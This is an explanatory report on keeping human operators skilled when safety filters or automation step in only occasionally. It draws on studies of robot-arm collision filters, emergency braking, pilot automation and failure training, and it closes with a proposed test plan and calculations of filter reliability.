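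Designers can also choose which part of the input a filter corrects. In Chaubey and colleagues' method, each part of the input has a weight, and the filter changes parts with higher weights less. Suppose an operator moves an arm forward at 4 cm/s with no sideways movement, and the arm will clear an obstacle only if its forward speed is at most 2 cm/s greater than its sideways speed. With equal weights, the filter sends 3 cm/s forward and 1 cm/s sideways, steering round the obstacle for the operator. If sideways changes are weighted nine times as heavily, it sends 2.2 cm/s forward and 0.2 cm/s sideways. The arm mostly slows down, and the operator still has to find the way round. The second setting should preserve more skill, though an experiment would have to confirm it.

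A full takeover takes the most practice away from the operator, so it makes sense only when no milder response would work in time. A designer can combine these responses so that the system warns the operator if there is time, then slows the arm, and stops it only at the last safe point.

### How to tell the operator what happened

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe work by Silva and Hansman on how pilots lose track of an aircraft's flight management system. Silva and Hansman distinguished three kinds of mismatch and proposed a remedy for each:

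| Mismatch | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The system changes mode and the pilot doesn't realise | A prominent signal |
| The pilot believes the mode has changed, but it hasn't | Training and cross-checks |
| The system changes to a different mode from the one the pilot expects | Both |

A safety filter can add to a driver's braking without the driver noticing, so the driver needs a signal at that moment, such as a distinct vibration. A driver can also wrongly believe that emergency braking is on, and so needs a habit of checking before setting off.

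An explanation of why the machine acted can wait until the operator has time for it. After a run, a display could replay the approach and show where the operator's own input would have taken the arm. Schmidt and Shapiro's results with delayed feedback suggest showing several replays together, though those results may not apply to an operator who can see the obstacle.

### How to return control

A filter that switches off at the same point where it switches on may turn on and off repeatedly near the limit. In a study by Roozendaal and colleagues, truck drivers gave better ratings to lane guidance that continued until the truck was well inside the lane. A filter could similarly use two thresholds, switching on near the limit and off further inside it.

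Frequent changes of control also seem to worsen performance. In one early study described in Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, people did three flight tasks, one of which, tracking, alternated between manual control and two-minute periods of automation. A preliminary analysis found that performance was worse in sessions with more switches. This may be partly because people who were struggling asked for help more often, but in half of the sessions the computer imposed a switching pattern taken from another participant, which reduces this concern. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* also gives such problems with handovers as a reason not to rely on alternating control in the long term.

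The handover should be simple. O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which a clumsy interface reduced pilots' situation awareness when an unexpected task came up, but not during routine flying.

After stopping a robot arm, the filter could hold it still until the operator lets the joystick return to the centre. This would prevent the problem in the earlier lunar lander example, where a pilot pushes harder when a command is blocked, and the stronger command suddenly takes effect. The filter couldn't hold a car still on a motorway, so it would have to return control gradually.

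### A brief return to manual control

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a related idea in their 1996 experiment. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions on the same three tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, with the engine task automated. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, while in another group only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. For the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

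Two papers in Morrison's collection report what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. All the groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then took over the task manually for a period. In the ten minutes after that, they detected an average of 60% of failures, compared with roughly 30% for the comparison group. The advantage shrank over the following blocks, but in a further study a second manual period helped to sustain it. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period.

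The comparison group had no interruption, so the benefit may have come partly from a change of activity rather than from manual control. A later study also did not find the effect. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones (2007) gave half of 54 students repeated five-minute periods of manual control. These students detected more malfunctions during those periods, but the improvement did not carry over once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the carry-over may be unreliable. The study had nine students in each combination of conditions, too few to tell which explanation is right.

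These experiments measured how well people noticed failures, not whether they kept a manual skill. The remedy also has to be adapted for occasional assistance, because the operator already has manual control most of the time and the machine has taken over recovery from danger. Switching off a car's emergency braking for a week would remove the protection but probably give the driver no emergency to practise on. The equivalent of a manual period is a simulated emergency that the operator has to handle alone.

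### Training that includes failures

Operators could also experience the assistance failing before they depend on it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

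In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then stayed silent on the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures. The second group also checked the system more often while everything seemed normal, making 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14.

When the aid stayed silent again, on the thirteenth fault, 22% of the warned group missed the fault, close to the other group's 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from one real failure what the warning had failed to teach them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise found that failures change how people use an aid more than good experience does.

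The training helped only with the kind of failure it included. On the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training became better at checking diagnoses but did not do more checking while the aid was silent.

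Training for emergency braking should therefore include both an obstacle that the system misses and a case where the system brakes for no reason. Bahner and colleagues tested only 23 students, who had trained earlier the same day, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. A driver who sees one simulated failure and then has a year without any may well stop expecting them. Another limitation is that the training improved the students' checking, which is different from the skill of recovering from a failure.

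### Does adaptive automation preserve skill?

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine during the work. The trigger can be an event, the operator's performance or workload, or a physiological signal. Occasional assistance is a special case in which the trigger is the approach to a safety limit. It could also adapt to the operator by intervening closer to that limit as they improve.

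*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies as evidence that adaptive automation has several benefits, including maintaining skills. One of the seven is the 1996 experiment, which measured failure detection. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation and found that none had measured long-term skill retention. Two had tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

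O'Hara and Higgins found very little research on whether adaptive automation helps operators notice and manage failures, though what they found tentatively suggested that it does. Most of the studies they reviewed used inexperienced participants and greatly simplified tasks. They also warned that a shift in control can interrupt the operator, or cause mode errors if the operator doesn't know what the new arrangement requires.

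It is not clear who should control the shifts either. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control according to the electrical activity of the participant's brain. Other participants had the task switch at the same times, regardless of their own brain activity. Performance did not differ significantly, but people prone to complacency had better situation awareness when the switches followed their own brain activity.

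In the second experiment, participants who pressed a button to get ten seconds of automation managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than people who received the same switches without choosing them. The early study in Morrison's collection, however, had found that switching did less harm when operators controlled it. Its automated periods lasted two minutes, so participants had to choose less often.

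*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* describes a compromise for simulated robot-arm tasks, in which the system shifts control by default but the operator can override it. This improved performance, but performance with the help available does not measure operators' skill.

### What aviation regulators advise

Regulators have acted on the risk of skill loss without waiting for long-term experiments. In a January 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and to let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights, for example when the workload is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued similar advice that year, and the FAA's 2022 advisory circular on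 flightpath management also covers manual flying.

Hand-flying in easy conditions keeps pilots in practice at controlling the aircraft, but it may do little to maintain the thinking skills that Casner and colleagues found their pilots had lost. For example, if the flight director stays on, pilots practise following its cues rather than working out the route. A calm flight also gives them no practice at recovery.

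US regulations deal with recovery separately. Since March 2019, they have required airline pilots to practise rare situations in a simulator, including full stalls, upsets (in which the aircraft reaches an abnormal attitude or speed) and manual flight without reliable airspeed readings. Loss of those readings set off the Air France 447 emergency, and most of the pilots in Casner's study handled it badly. Combining ordinary practice at work with recovery practice in a simulator would also suit people who use occasional assistance.

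### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

A system that records its own interventions seems to offer a cheap measure of skill. If a robot arm's filter acted 12 times in 100 runs last month and 6 times this month, the operator may have improved. But the same fall could have other causes:

| | Close approaches in 100 runs | Share in which the filter acts | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 60 | 20% | 12 |
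| This month, if control improved | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| This month, if the operator was more cautious or the layout was easier | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| This month, if control got worse but close approaches were rarer | 15 | 40% | 6 |

In the last row, the intervention rate has halved even though the operator has become twice as likely to need help in a close approach. A faulty sensor that misses obstacles could also reduce the number of interventions.

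Some of these explanations are easy to separate with better records. A cautious operator will usually take longer or keep further from obstacles, and a log of the layouts will show whether the work became easier. The most useful check is to have operators repeat a standard course without assistance while the filter runs in the background and counts the moments when it would have acted. This count can be compared between months, and between people who normally have assistance and people who don't.

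### A test plan for a robot arm

Suppose a company wants to know whether a collision filter preserves its operators' skill. They use a joystick to guide an arm through narrow passages, much as in Chaubey and colleagues' experiment with a real arm. Unassisted operators will hit things, so the study should take place in a simulator, or with soft obstacles and a slow arm. It could run as follows:

1. Everyone trains without assistance until they complete nine runs out of ten without contact. They then take a first unassisted test, which gives the researchers a baseline.
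2. The researchers randomly assign people to three groups for four weeks of practice. One practises unassisted, one has the collision filter, and one has continuous guidance, a constant force on the joystick towards the middle of the passage. All three practise for the same amount of time on the same layouts.
3. In the last practice session, which takes place in a simulator, the arm suddenly drifts towards an obstacle. The assistance stays silent, although people in the two assisted groups have no reason to think it is off.
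4. Everyone then takes an unassisted test, knowing that the assistance is off, and takes another after four weeks without practice. The researchers record the first attempt separately.
5. Both tests include recovery tasks, which start with the arm already moving towards an obstacle and about a second from hitting it.

The researchers should tell participants beforehand that the assistance may fail. This is fairer to them, and Bahner and colleagues' results suggest it won't spoil the silent trial, since most of the students they warned still missed the first failure. But far fewer missed the second, so each person can provide only one silent trial unaffected by an earlier failure.

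The silent trial therefore requires many participants. If the true collision rates in it are 30% for unassisted people and 50% for people with the filter, the researchers need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three groups, that is 279 people, about four times as many as in Chaubey and colleagues' maze study.

To show that skill has survived, the researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter and then test whether they can rule it out. Failing to find a difference is not enough. If the filter really causes no loss, 64 people in each group give about an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of half a standard deviation. People lose about that much accuracy in six months without practice, at the average rate in the 2025 meta-analysis of skill retention.

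The different tests help to identify what has gone wrong:

| People who had the filter, compared with those who practised unassisted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Do as well on ordinary runs but worse on recovery tasks | The filter took away practice at recovery |
| Do as well in both unassisted tests but worse in the silent trial | They kept the skill but relied on the filter |
| Do worse on the first unassisted run but soon catch up | They had changed their habits, or relearned quickly |
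| Do worse throughout both unassisted tests | They lost skill more generally |

The continuous-guidance group shows whether any loss is specific to the filter. If both assisted groups do equally badly at recovery, making the assistance occasional has not protected that skill. Four weeks is short compared with a working life, so the company should repeat the unassisted test every few months with operators who use the filter at work.

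### How many trials show that the filter is reliable?

The company also needs to know how often the filter fails to prevent a collision, because this determines how often operators will need the skill. If the filter misses 1% of dangerous approaches, the chance that it handles *n* independent approaches without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 approaches this is about 37%, so a record of 100 without a miss would not be surprising.

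To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, testers need enough trials that a filter with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Testers therefore need 299 trials without a miss. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives about the highest miss rate compatible with them, so 300 clean trials give 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. If testers allow for one miss, they need 473 trials. At the same level of confidence, Chaubey and colleagues' five clean trials with a real arm are compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%.

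The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the dangers that will arise at work. Repeating one approach 300 times shows only that the filter can handle that approach. Testers should vary the speed, direction, obstacles and lighting, and include delays and sensor faults.

Checking for false interventions requires far more testing because safe moments are much more common than dangerous ones. To show that the filter acts needlessly in fewer than one safe moment in a million, testers would need to observe about three million safe moments without a false intervention. At one judgement a second, that would take more than 800 hours of operation, and probably much longer in practice because consecutive seconds are rarely independent.
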